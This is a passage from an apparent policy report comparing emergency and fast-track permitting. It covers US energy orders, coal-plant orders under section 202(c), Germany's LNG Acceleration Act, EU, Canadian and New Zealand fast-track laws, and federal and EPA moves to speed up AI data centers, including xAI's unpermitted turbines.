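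Anfield Energy's Velvet-Wood mine in San Juan County, Utah, was the first project to go through the process. The company wanted to reopen an old uranium and vanadium mine and develop a nearby deposit. In the Department of the Interior's *Interior Expedites Permitting for Critical Energy Project to Address National Energy Emergency*, Secretary Doug Burgum called the fast review "exactly the kind of decisive action we need". The department approved the mine in May 2025, after a 14-day review.

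Velvet-Wood was an easy case because miners had worked the site before and the plan disturbed only about three acres of new ground. Anfield did not break ground until November, almost six months after the approval, and it still needed Utah's permission to restart the mill that would process the ore. A 14-day review of a large new mine or power plant would be harder, because scientists cannot survey a site for seasonal wildlife or model its groundwater in two weeks unless someone has already collected the data.

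A fast review also gives opponents grounds for a legal challenge. Brett Hartl of the Center for Biological Diversity told S&P Global that developers should be wary because the procedures seemed "extraordinarily legally vulnerable". He cited a 30-day comment period in the Administrative Procedure Act, but that act sets no such period for individual permits. The better argument is that Interior wrote its emergency rule for urgent action against immediate harm, such as work after a wildfire, and a mine that will take months to open hardly fits. Since Hartl's comments, *Seven County* and the 2026 permitting act have reduced what a challenger could gain from winning.

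The Army Corps of Engineers has its own emergency procedures for permits to fill wetlands and work in rivers. Its rules define an emergency as a situation that would cause an unacceptable hazard to life, a significant loss of property, or immediate and unforeseen economic hardship if the Corps followed its normal timetable. In February 2025 the Corps marked hundreds of pending applications as emergencies, then withdrew the labels after a public outcry. In April it put a planned oil pipeline tunnel under the Straits of Mackinac, in Michigan, on an emergency schedule. This shortened the tunnel's environmental review, but the Corps still published a draft impact statement.

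Fifteen states sued Trump and the Corps in May 2025, arguing that no energy emergency existed and that the Corps was bypassing environmental and historic preservation rules, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. They also argued that the Corps had weakened states' rights over these permits, such as their power to protect water quality. By October 2026 the case had only reached a hearing on the government's motion to dismiss. The judge wondered how courts should handle "a single executive directive that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions", according to Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*. If the states have to challenge each permit separately, many projects will be finished before a court decides whether the emergency was real.

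### Emergency orders for power plants

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the Energy Department order power plants to run during a war or an emergency. The statute's examples of an emergency include a sudden increase in electricity demand and a shortage of generating equipment.

For decades, a power plant could be penalized for pollution it emitted while obeying a federal order to run. In 2005 the Department of Energy ordered a coal plant in Alexandria, Virginia, to keep running, and the state later fined its owner for the pollution. In 2015 Congress protected plants that obey these orders from both penalties and citizen lawsuits. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last no more than 90 days, though the department can renew it. The department must also limit the plant's hours and reduce the environmental harm as far as practicable.

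The department issued 23 orders in the 1940s and almost none for decades afterward, according to e-mc2.gr's *Unpacking Trump's Use of Emergency Powers to Prop Up Coal*. It used the power 12 times during Trump's first term and Biden's presidency, at the request of utilities or grid operators. Most wanted to exceed an emissions limit briefly.

In May 2025 the department began issuing orders that no plant owner had requested. The first kept the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, days before it was due to close. Consumers Energy, the owner, had spent years arranging replacement power, and state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. The department renewed the order every 90 days. The fifth order, in May 2026, took the total extension to 444 days, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump administration illegally extends costly Michigan coal plant* (2026).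 Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists other orders covering coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado.

Estimates of the extra cost at Campbell conflict. Canary Media reported that the company's lawyer told the court the net cost had been $43 million so far. The Environmental Defense Fund estimated the cost to consumers at $180 million from the company's filings.

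Michigan, two other states and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first Campbell order. On September 11, 2026, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously ruled against the department in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Pillard wrote that section 202(c) applies only when a substantial shortage of electricity calls for immediate action that the federal government, rather than the states, has to take. For almost a century, states have decided which power plants to build and close. Pillard wrote that the department's reading would let it pick its preferred power sources in any state and ignore that planning.

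The ruling was the first by a court on the new coal orders, according to Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026). Its reasoning threatens the later orders, since opponents have challenged several of them in the same court. It also weakens any plan to use section 202(c) for data centers. The department could cite the statute's reference to a sudden increase in demand, but the ruling leaves growth that utilities can foresee years ahead to state planning. Even without the ruling, section 202(c) would be of little use for construction, because the department can order an existing plant to run or connect to the grid but cannot approve a new one.

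### Whether officials use these powers more widely over time

The border waiver power has grown the most, and Congress was partly responsible. In 2005 it widened the power from two laws to all laws. In 2006 it defined control of the border as preventing all unlawful entries, which no amount of wall can fully achieve. The Department of Homeland Security (2025) cites that definition in its waivers as a reason to build more. Secretaries widened the power further by using it first near a busy crossing near San Diego and later in remote canyons in Big Bend.

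The growth has been uneven. Obama's secretaries issued no waivers and Biden's issued one, so the use of waivers depends heavily on who is president and whether Congress provides money. But neither administration persuaded Congress to repeal the power, so the next president could use it immediately.

Section 202(c) shows that an old emergency power can also take on a new purpose after decades of light use. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand*, Michigan's attorney general argued that the department had never before delayed a plant's retirement without a request from a utility or local government. The national security clause of the Endangered Species Act went unused for nearly half a century before Hegseth invoked it. The chip exemption is harder to apply more broadly because Congress tied it to one subsidy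 program and set a deadline for its most generous route.

Court review may explain part of the difference between the border and the power plants. In both cases an official claimed that a condition in the statute, "high illegal entry" or "emergency", covered a situation that earlier officials had mostly left alone. The judges in Michigan's case had the power to review that claim and rejected it, while the Supreme Court found that the trial judge in the Big Bend case probably lacked that power. A standing waiver for data centers or power plants would therefore be much easier to extend if Congress copied the border law's limits on lawsuits as well as its waiver.

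## Emergency and fast-track laws outside the United States

Since 2022, Germany, the European Union, Canada and New Zealand have each passed laws to speed up or skip environmental review for projects they wanted built. Germany went furthest by exempting a list of gas projects from environmental impact assessment (EIA), the European counterpart of NEPA's impact statement. It opened its first terminal less than ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The other three laws mostly keep some review but change who decides or how much weight the project's benefits carry. None of the four laws was written for AI, although several countries have eased planning rules for data centers or chip factories.

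### Germany's gas shortage

Russia supplied more than half of the gas that Germany imported in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the German government wanted to replace Russian gas with liquefied natural gas (LNG), which ships can carry. Germany lacked the infrastructure to receive LNG on its own coast, as the law professor Kment pointed out. On February 27, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced two terminals on the North Sea, at Wilhelmshaven and Brunsbüttel. Russia cut the flow through its main pipeline to Germany in June and stopped it around the start of September.

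Germany's governing parties introduced the LNG Acceleration Act on May 10, 2022. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed it on May 19, and the upper house approved it the next day. The Christian Democrats, the main opposition party, supported it, and the Left party voted against it. Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister, was responsible for the terminals.

### What the LNG Acceleration Act removed

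Germany's act to speed up the use of liquefied natural gas, the *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022), covers only the terminals and pipelines named in an annex, plus the harbor works and heating equipment they need. In section 3, parliament declared these projects urgent and in the "overriding public interest", which counts heavily in their favor when German authorities weigh them against harm to nature. A developer therefore no longer had to show that the country needed the project. In the lecture slides *Die Beschleunigung des LNG-Ausbaus*, Holznagel called this a proven way to speed up approvals.

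Section 4 required the permitting authority to skip the EIA if approving the project quickly could make a relevant contribution to managing or averting a gas supply crisis. Because averting a crisis was enough, the authority could use the exemption even when gas was not short. *LNG-Anbindungsleitung ETL 179.100* (2023), published in April 2023 by Lower Saxony's mining and energy authority, the Landesamt für Bergbau, Energie und Geologie, gives the reasons for skipping the assessment of a pipeline at Stade. Gas prices had by then fallen far below their 2022 peak. The exemption applied to floating terminals, their connecting pipelines and harbor works, but terminals on land still needed a full assessment.

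Projects without an EIA still had to meet the standards in pollution, water and nature law, but the act loosened several of those too:

- **Public comment:** The authority displayed the application for one week, instead of the usual month, and took objections for one more week. A public hearing became optional.
- **Early construction:** Work could start before the application was complete, and before the public had seen it, if the authority expected to approve the project.
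- **Repairing damage to nature:** The authority could wait up to two years after approval to decide how the developer must compensate for habitat loss. The developer then had three years to begin.
- **Water:** Authorities had to assume that a terminal's intake and discharge of water would not normally cause unacceptable harm.

Before approving an exempted project, the authority had to publish its draft decision, the main documents and its reasons for skipping the environmental impact assessment, but only for four days. The environment ministry also had to inform the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

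Parliament attached limits that the American overrides described earlier mostly lack. Terminals must stop handling LNG by the end of 2043 and can operate after that only with climate-neutral hydrogen or fuels made from it. The developer of a terminal on land generally had to prove that it could convert the site to ammonia for no more than 15% of the construction cost. Most of the faster procedures expired on June 30, 2025, and Lexmea's online copy of the statute, *LNG-Beschleunigungsgesetz*, now shows sections 1 to 4 as deleted.

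### How Wilhelmshaven opened in ten months

Habeck attended the first pile-driving at Wilhelmshaven on May 5, 2022, five days before the bill reached parliament. Crews finished the jetty on November 15, after 194 days. The *Höegh Esperanza*, a ship fitted out as a floating terminal, arrived in mid-December, and Scholz opened the terminal on December 17. Gas entered the grid four days later through a new pipeline about 26 kilometers long.

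Skipping the EIA helped, since a normal assessment would have been hard to finish before that winter. But Wilhelmshaven was also an unusually easy site. It had deep water and an existing jetty that crews could extend, and the plant that turns LNG back into gas was already on board the ship. The federal government chartered ships and paid for much of the program. In 2020, the energy company Uniper had dropped a plan for an LNG terminal there because too few customers would commit to using it, so the obstacle before the war was a lack of demand, as it was for the Alaska gas pipeline.

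Nobody knows how many months the exemption saved. The bill, as printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, does not estimate how much effort companies would save, because authorities would decide on each exemption separately. As a rough contrast, the onshore terminal at Stade went through a full EIA and received its permit in late 2023, but its developers did not expect to open it until 2027, mainly because a terminal on land takes years to build.

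### The lawsuits

The act sent all challenges straight to the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for such cases, and a lawsuit did not automatically stop construction. Opponents could still argue that the exemption broke European law, which the German parliament cannot change on its own.

An EU directive requires assessments for many large projects but lets a country exempt a specific project in "exceptional cases". The country must meet several conditions, including considering whether another form of assessment would be suitable, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2022). Ziehm (2023), in a legal opinion published by the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, argued that much of the act violated European law. She warned that early construction could unlawfully put parts of the project in place before anyone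 had enough information to judge it.

In *Planfeststellung einer LNG-Anbindungsleitung* (2023), a ruling on an LNG connecting pipeline, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht held that excluding an EIA under section 4 does not breach EU law. In January 2024, the court refused an urgent request to block a longer construction period for another LNG pipeline, which crews were covering with stone where it crossed reefs (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2024). The applicant had complained that the authority had neither carried out an EIA nor consulted conservation groups.

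In a case about the terminal at Lubmin, on the Baltic, the claimant argued that the authority had never displayed documents from January 2023 that it later called decisive, according to the decision in the legal database Omnilex (2024). By the time of that decision, in November 2024, the terminal ship had already moved to Mukran, on the island of Rügen. A ruling for the claimant could have established that the approval was unlawful but could not have prevented the terminal from operating.

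### The dispute over excess capacity

Parliament added Mukran to the act's list in July 2023, after Germany had got through the winter without a gas shortage. Residents of Rügen, which depends on tourism, objected strongly. Environmental groups and some energy economists argued that the country was building far more import capacity than it would use.

Their case grew stronger over the next two years. LNG landed at German ports made up only about 7% of the country's gas imports in 2023 and 8% in 2024, while Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium supplied most of the rest by pipeline. The floating terminal planned for Stade fell into a contract dispute, and its state-owned operator rented the ship out in 2025 without having put it into service there. In December 2024 the European Commission approved about €4 billion in public money to cover the operator's expected losses.

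The government replied that spare terminals were insurance against a cold winter or the loss of another pipeline. This defense is reasonable for the projects approved in 2022, when nobody knew how much gas Germany would save or how much its neighbors could send. It is weaker for those added in 2023, when officials had evidence from one winter. Parliament had also declared each project necessary in the statute, which removed the step at which a permitting authority would have asked whether the country needed it.

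### The EU's presumption for renewable energy

The energy shortage also led the EU to speed up wind, solar and other renewable projects. National governments adopted Regulation 2022/2577 in December 2022 under Article 122 of the EU's founding treaty, an emergency clause (EUR-Lex). The clause allows governments to act through the Council of the European Union without a vote in the European Parliament.

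The European Union (2022) explained in the regulation's opening text that it had chosen measures countries could apply quickly without major changes to their own procedures. The main one is a presumption that renewable energy projects are in the overriding public interest and serve public health and safety. It covers power plants, their grid connections, the grid itself and storage, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Adopts Fast-track Permit-granting Process for Renewable Energy Projects*. Countries could also use the regulation for pending permit applications if this sped up the process and respected other people's existing rights.

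The presumption matters most when a project would damage a protected habitat or species. European law generally allows such damage only if there is no better alternative and the project serves an overriding public interest. The presumption covers only the public-interest condition, and an opponent can rebut it with clear evidence of major harm that nobody can mitigate or compensate for. Projects usually still need an EIA, but the regulation let countries skip it in areas that they had already set aside for renewables and studied as a whole. It also set short deadlines, such as three months for permits to put solar panels on buildings.

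National and local authorities issue the permits, so there is no EU list of approved projects. Germany used the option to skip assessments in designated wind areas, and its approvals of onshore wind turbines rose from roughly 4 gigawatts in 2022 to about 14 in 2024. Germany had also passed its own wind laws in 2022, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the EU regulation.

The regulation was supposed to last 18 months. In November 2023 the European Commission proposed an extension, arguing that world gas markets were still very tight (*Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2022/2577*, 2023). National governments reached a political agreement three weeks later (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2022/2577*, 2023) and kept some provisions in force until mid-2025. By then the EU had written a similar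 presumption into its permanent renewable energy law, largely turning the emergency rule for renewables into ordinary law. Germany, by contrast, let its gas exemption expire.

### Canada's Building Canada Act

President Trump imposed tariffs on Canadian goods in early 2025 and talked of making Canada the 51st state. Mark Carney, who became prime minister that March, promised to build infrastructure that would make the country less dependent on the United States. His government introduced the Building Canada Act on June 6, as part of Bill C-5. The House of Commons approved that part of the bill on June 20 by 306 votes to 31, according to myparliament.ca's *Vote details* (2025), with support from the Conservatives, the main opposition party. The Parliament of Canada's *C-5, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2025) records that the Senate had arranged to study the subject before the bill arrived.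 The Senate passed the bill on June 26.

The *Building Canada Act* (2025) lets Canada's federal cabinet add a project to a list of "national interest projects". Once a project is listed, the law treats every official finding required for a federal permit as already made in the project's favor. Officials no longer decide whether to approve the project, as they would in an ordinary review, but they do consult on what conditions to impose. The developer still has to submit the usual studies and pay the fees. A minister then issues a single document that counts as all the federal permits named in it.

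Several safeguards remain. The cabinet needs a province's written consent if the project falls within an area that only provinces may regulate. The nuclear and energy regulators must confirm that a project they oversee is safe before the minister can issue the document. The minister must publish the studies and explain why the government rejected any department's advice. The act has no clause barring lawsuits.

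A large project still needs a federal impact assessment, though it skips the stage at which officials decide whether one is necessary. But the cabinet has a second power, under section 22, to exempt a listed project from any part of the laws named in a schedule, including the Fisheries Act, the Species at Risk Act and the Impact Assessment Act itself. Bulowski reported in *Bill C-5 passes the House of Commons vote after accelerated process* that opposition parties protected some statutes from this power, among them the Criminal Code and the Indian Act, but left most environmental laws subject to it. The powers to list and exempt projects end after five years.

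Canada's constitution protects Indigenous rights, and an ordinary statute cannot remove them. The Government of Canada says it must therefore consult affected Indigenous peoples twice, before it lists a project and again before it sets the project's conditions. Nine First Nations in Ontario sued in July 2025, arguing that the act was unconstitutional.

The cabinet listed its first project on October 1, 2026, more than 15 months after the act passed. The project, Pacific Link, is an oil pipeline that would run about 1,250 kilometers from Alberta to the coast near Vancouver and would cost an estimated C$35.2 billion to C$43.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Canada lists Pacific Link oil pipeline project of national interest* (2026). The government aims to settle the conditions by September 1, 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney lists the West Coast Oil Pipeline*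 (2026). The pipeline's developers still have to map the route and carry out ecological surveys.

Pacific Link was still the only project on the Government of Canada's list on October 19. The government had referred 28 initiatives to a new Major Projects Office, but a referral brings only help with coordination and financing. The government had also begun the process of listing two northern road projects and a nuclear waste repository, according to ReNew Canada's *Feds name first 3 infrastructure projects for potential fast-track approvals*.

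In September 2026 the government proposed going further with Bill C-39, the Building Canada Strong Act. The bill would set a one-year deadline for many federal reviews, allow some preparatory work before an assessment is finished, and create "regions of national interest". In those regions, a project that met standard conditions could count as already approved, according to The Pointer's *‘Building Canada Wrong’* (2026). Jeronimo Kataquapit, an Indigenous youth leader, complained to the newspaper that the bill lacked the earlier act's five-year limit.

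The House passed Bill C-39 on December 3 by 169 votes to 153, and it is now before the Senate. Every opposition party voted against it, so the Liberals needed their slim majority (Ha, 2026, *Liberal MPs pass contentious Bill C-39, legislation set to go to Senate*). The Conservatives had backed the bill in October. According to Percival, in *Canada Moves To Strengthen Economic Independence From US*, they withdrew their support over concerns about workers' rights and because they thought the bill would not do enough about delays. One Conservative member asked what good a one-year review was if officials could keep pausing the clock.

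### New Zealand's Fast-track Approvals Act

New Zealand's three governing parties passed the Fast-track Approvals Act in December 2024 against the votes of Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori. The country faced no war, shortage or foreign threat, but the center-right government elected in 2023 argued that slow permits were holding back housing, infrastructure and exports. The Act had a precedent in a temporary fast-track law that a Labour government introduced in 2020 to help the economy recover from COVID-19.

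The government first wanted three ministers to make the final decisions. After a public outcry, it gave that role to panels of independent experts, although the infrastructure minister still controls much of the access to them. The act lists 149 projects that can apply directly, and the minister can refer others. With one application, a project can get a panel's approval under the main planning law and under separate laws on conservation, wildlife and historic sites.

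Panels study environmental effects and set conditions, but they must give the most weight to the act's purpose of helping projects with significant regional or national benefits. A panel may generally refuse a project for its harms only if they are out of proportion to those benefits. It invites comments from councils, Māori groups, neighbors and certain others, but not from the general public. Opponents can appeal only on points of law.

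New Zealand's fast-track panels had approved 39 projects by December 4, 2026, according to News Wire's *New Zealand’s largest ironsand mine at Taharoa gets fast-track approval* (2026). The Taharoa mine already produces about 45,000 tonnes of sand a day, and its planned expansion would raise output by two-thirds. Many of the approvals are for expansions like this one, and approval does not mean construction has started.

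The government's comparisons can overstate the time saved. In the New Zealand Government's *Stella Passage Development fast-tracked* (2026), ministers contrasted the seven years that the Port of Tauranga's expansion had spent in the ordinary system with about five months under the new act. The five months run from the appointment of the panel. The port applied in January 2026 and received approval in September, so the full wait was about eight months. It had also had seven years to prepare its evidence. Similarly, the New Zealand Government's *Hunua Quarry development fast-tracked* (2026) reported a four-month approval that took about seven months from the application. Across all projects, approval took an average of 118 working days, or more than five months, after officials accepted an application as complete.

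The new test may also change which projects are approved. Officials turned down a salmon farm off Stewart Island in August 2023 under the COVID-19 law, and a panel approved it three years later under the new act, according to the New Zealand Government's *Open ocean salmon farm Fast-tracked* (2026). The applicant may have improved its proposal in the meantime, so the new test may not explain the different outcome. But a law that puts most weight on a project's benefits is likely to allow some projects that a more neutral test would stop.

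### Data centers and chip factories

Other governments have mostly helped AI infrastructure by moving decisions to the national level or setting deadlines. Britain has named several AI Growth Zones since 2025, where it promises faster planning decisions and grid connections. Since January 2026, developers of large data centers in England have been able to ask a national minister, rather than the local council, to decide on their projects. Environmental impact assessment (EIA) rules still apply. In January 2026 the government conceded that its approval of a data center at Iver, west of London, was unlawful, because ministers had relied on promised environmental measures to avoid an EIA without making sure that the developer would carry them out.

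In 2023, France created a status for "projects of major national interest", meant for factories that serve the energy transition or national sovereignty. The status lets the state issue the building permit in place of the mayor and helps the project get past local zoning and species protection rules. In June 2025, the National Assembly approved a bill that would extend the status to large data centers.

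The EU has applied part of its approach to renewables to chip factories. Under the European Chips Act of 2023, authorities applying habitat and water law may treat certain subsidized or strategic chip plants as being in the overriding public interest. This provision is weaker than the presumption for wind and solar farms because authorities can decline to use it.

South Korea has one of the stronger rules, under which certain permits for strategic industries take effect automatically if the responsible authority does not act within 60 days. Parliament made this change after the city of Yeoju held up the water supply for a huge SK Hynix chip complex in nearby Yongin until late 2022. By early 2026, lawmakers were also considering a special law to speed up AI data center projects.

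Japan had less environmental review to override because its national assessment law applies to listed types of project, such as roads, dams and power plants, and ordinary factories are not on the list. The Taiwanese company TSMC received large subsidies for its first Japanese chip factory, in Kumamoto, which it began building in April 2022 and opened in February 2024. Finding land was a harder problem for later factories, and in 2023 the government moved to make it easier to build strategic factories on farmland.

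Canada has come closest to connecting its override law with AI. According to Mondaq's *Fast tracking Canada’s future*, the government linked some of the projects it referred to the Major Projects Office with "data sovereignty", meaning Canadian control over where data is stored and processed. The cabinet had not listed a data center by mid-October 2026. If it did, the center would receive the same favorable findings as Pacific Link. None of these measures frees a large data center from environmental assessment as fully as Germany freed its floating gas terminals.

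### What the comparison can show

| Law | How it passed | What it had produced by late 2026 | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, LNG Acceleration Act | Within two weeks, with support from the main opposition | Floating terminals at Wilhelmshaven, Brunsbüttel, Lubmin and Mukran | Most of it expired in June 2025 |
| EU, Regulation 2022/2577 | By national governments, without a vote in the European Parliament | No separate count of projects | Last provisions ran to mid-2025; a similar presumption is now permanent |
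| Canada, Building Canada Act | In 20 days, with support from the main opposition | One project listed, none approved | Main powers end in 2030 |
| New Zealand, Fast-track Approvals Act | In about nine months, on the governing parties' votes | 39 projects approved | No end date |

Passing a law quickly does not guarantee quick construction. Canada passed its law almost as fast as Germany, but Germany already had a site, a ship and a government willing to pay, while Pacific Link did not yet have a final route.

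These countries also differ from the United States in how easily they can pass an override and how far it can go. A prime minister with a majority can usually pass such a law, whereas Senator Manchin needed three attempts to get one pipeline through Congress. But Congress faces fewer legal limits than Germany, which has to follow EU directives, or Canada, which has to respect constitutional Indigenous rights. New Zealand's parliament faces the fewest, because its courts cannot strike down a statute. German states mostly apply federal environmental law, and Lower Saxony wanted the terminals, so the federal government did not face the separate state permits and county zoning that an American data center needs.

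The four laws are weak evidence of how often governments choose an override, because they leave out countries that faced similar pressure and kept their rules. New Zealand passed its law without an emergency, so an emergency is not necessary. Only Germany's statute itself exempted specific large projects from the EIA, and Germany passed it when households and factories might have run out of gas the following winter. A government that wanted the same exemption for data centers would have to point to a less immediate danger, such as falling behind a rival country in AI.

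## Federal orders and rule changes for data centers

President Biden issued an order to speed up data center construction in January 2025, and President Trump replaced it with his own six months later. Both presidents cited competition in AI. Neither order exempted data centers as a class from environmental law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since issued or proposed narrower changes to its air pollution rules. The most valuable relief so far went to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which ran dozens of gas turbines without air permits after local and state regulators decided it did not need the permits.

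### Biden's order

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. According to the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), he told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites on their own land and lease them to companies for "frontier" data centers, those able to develop the most advanced AI models. The target was to start construction by January 1, 2026, and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

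The departments had until June 30 to choose the companies and aimed to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025, which left about six months for permits. Biden kept NEPA, the Endangered Species Act and air permits in force but tried to speed up the reviews and permitting they required. The Defense Department was to write one broad review of AI data centers that the study for each site could build on. Officials were to finish consultations on endangered species within 90 days where feasible. Biden also asked the departments to prefer land away from protected waters, rare species and areas with bad air, which would leave less to review.

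In return, companies had to bring enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour and pay for the agencies' environmental reviews.

### Trump's order

Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, before any company had built a data center under it. His replacement, Executive Order 14318, covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI work. It also covers the projects that supply them, including power lines, chip factories and power plants. According to the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a project can qualify in any of four ways:

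- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of demand.
- It protects national security.
- One of four cabinet secretaries designates it.

A data center must exceed 100 megawatts to meet the order's definition, so the $500 million route matters mainly for suppliers, such as a transformer factory. Trump dropped the clean power condition. The order lists equipment for gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other sources that can run on demand, but does not mention wind or solar.

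Trump told agencies to identify categorical exclusions that could cover these projects and to write new ones. The exclusions must still meet NEPA's usual test, so an agency could more easily justify one for a short power line than for a large data center with its own power plant.

The order comes closest to a NEPA exemption in its treatment of federal money. Trump asked the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives for data centers. This aid could have brought private projects under NEPA, as chip subsidies did before Congress intervened. To prevent this, he told agencies to presume that they lack substantial control over a project if federal aid covers less than 50% of its cost. Congress set a 10% limit for chip factory grants by statute, whereas Trump's presumption is only an instruction to agencies. A court would apply NEPA's own test, which depends on an agency's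 control over how a company uses the money, so a data center with a 40% grant could still need review.

Under the order, a federal council can also list a data center under FAST-41, a 2015 law that lets it coordinate the permits for a large project and publish a timetable. Listing a project does not approve it. Wildlife agencies are to hold one consultation covering the next ten years of common construction work at federal sites, instead of a separate one for each data center. Trump also told the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to offer land.

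Every instruction in the order is subject to existing law, and none binds a state or county. The law firm Williams Mullen's *Beat the AI Clock* (2026) warned developers that some local governments were becoming more cautious about data centers while the federal government tried to speed them up.

### What agencies did next

In July 2025, the Energy Department named four federal sites for data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The Interior Department had also approved the Nevada data center described earlier, but its appeals board put the approval on hold. Building on federal land can slow a developer down, because a lease or right-of-way normally requires NEPA review.

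In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers reissued its nationwide permits for work in wetlands and streams. It added data centers to the examples of commercial development that Nationwide Permit 39 covers. A developer can use the permit to fill up to half an acre, after notifying the Corps. Many data centers could probably have used the permit before, because it already covered commercial buildings in general. The change makes clear that data centers can qualify and keeps the half-acre limit.

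Most of the later changes came from EPA, which sets minimum requirements for the air permits that state and local agencies issue.

| Step | Date | Device | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141 | January 2025 | Faster timetable | Trump revoked it in July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14318 | July 2025 | Faster timetable, plus a presumption against NEPA review of some federal aid | In force |
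| Nationwide Permit 39 | January 2026 | General permit in place of individual ones, for small areas | Final |
| Rule on gas turbines | January 2026 | Possible future exclusion for portable turbines | Final, but the exclusion depends on another rule |
| Construction before an air permit | May 2026 | Earlier start | Proposed |
| Acid rain memo | July 2026 | Exemption from one program, by interpretation | Guidance, not a binding rule |
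| Public comment on smaller air permits | August 2026 | Removal of a federal procedural requirement | Proposed |
| Treating temporary turbines as mobile | Reported in September 2026 | Exemption from permits for stationary sources | EPA has not published a proposal |
| Ending the lawsuit against xAI | June 2026 | Non-enforcement | A federal judge rejected it in October 2026 |

In September 2025, in response to a request from TSMC, EPA said the company could start some work on its Arizona factory before it had an air permit. In May 2026 the agency proposed changing the definition of construction so that any company could build more of a data center while waiting for permission to install the equipment that pollutes. The rule was still only proposed on October 1, 2026, when EPA last updated *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. A state could still refuse the permit, but it would be under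 more pressure to approve it once a company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the site. Early construction of Germany's gas terminals raised a similar concern.

### The acid rain memo

In a memo issued on July 16, 2026, EPA concluded that the Clean Air Act's Acid Rain Program does not apply to power plants with no connection to the grid, which the industry calls "islanded". It reasoned that the program covers plants that sell electricity or have to report to the Energy Department as generating units, and islanded plants do neither. EPA (2026) said in a press release that this would give developers more choice about where and how quickly to build, but that a plant might come under the program if its owner later connected it to the grid.

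EPA's memo concerns one program, so the change was much smaller than the headline *Trump exempts data centres and rockets from environmental law* (Stan, 2026) suggested. Islanded plants must still meet the Clean Air Act's other requirements, including getting permits before construction, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026). EPA stated that the memo was not a final decision about any particular plant, and states may have their own rules. EPA took no public comment before issuing the memo, which WilmerHale thinks makes it easier for opponents to challenge in court or for a later administration to reverse.

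The memo may also have little effect on acid rain. The program caps sulfur dioxide and limits nitrogen oxides from coal plants, while most new data center plants burn natural gas, which contains very little sulfur. But neighbors of an islanded gas plant would lose the continuous emissions measurements that the program requires power plants to report publicly.

### Smaller permits and backup generators

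The Clean Air Act sets stricter requirements for "major" sources of pollution than for "minor" ones. States must currently seek public comment before issuing a minor-source permit. EPA's proposal would let them decide whether to do so, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't moves to suppress pushback on data centers*.

A large plant can count as a "minor" source if its owner keeps emissions just under the limit. In San Antonio, where a plant becomes a major source at 50 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the power company VoltaGrid has a permit for 49.97 tons (Harder, 2026, *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*). In July 2026, the Environmental Integrity Project, the Sierra Club and Public Citizen gave notice that they intended to sue over two data center campuses in the city. They allege that developers split two gas plants and 151 backup diesel generators among several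 minor-source permits, when the law required them to count the equipment together. If the groups are right, the developers avoided stricter pollution controls and a public hearing. Such splitting would still be illegal under EPA's proposal, but neighbors might not hear about a permit in time to object.

Data centers have also received one short-term exemption under an emergency law. During hot weather in spring and summer 2026, the Energy Department directed some grid operators to call on data centers' backup generators as a last resort before declaring a severe power emergency. It acted under section 202(c), which it had also used to keep coal plants open. EPA treats running the generators under these orders as emergency use, so the hours do not count toward the 50 a year that certain generators may run outside emergencies. The exemption lasts only as long as the emergency and does not make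 data centers easier to build.

### xAI's turbines

xAI opened a data center called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It could not get enough electricity from the grid at first, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers, about 35 of them by spring 2025 according to environmental groups. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, took the position that turbines staying in one place for less than a year did not need a permit. In July 2025, about a year after the first turbines arrived, it issued a permit for 15 of them. The county's air pollution board voted 6–1 that December to dismiss an appeal by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and a local group as moot, according to *Primary documents*, an unsigned online chronology.

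The company did the same thing on a larger scale in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to power a second data center. It started with 18 turbines in summer 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Mississippi regulators decided that the turbines needed no air permits as long as they remained mobile and temporary. In March 2026 the state approved permits for permanent turbines at the site. Our Tupelo reported that xAI expected to finish the permanent plant early in 2027 and planned to use the temporary turbines until then.

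The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce it. In May it asked the court to shut down the turbines until xAI had permits. It argued that machines more than 100 feet long and weighing 200,000 pounds were not mobile, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

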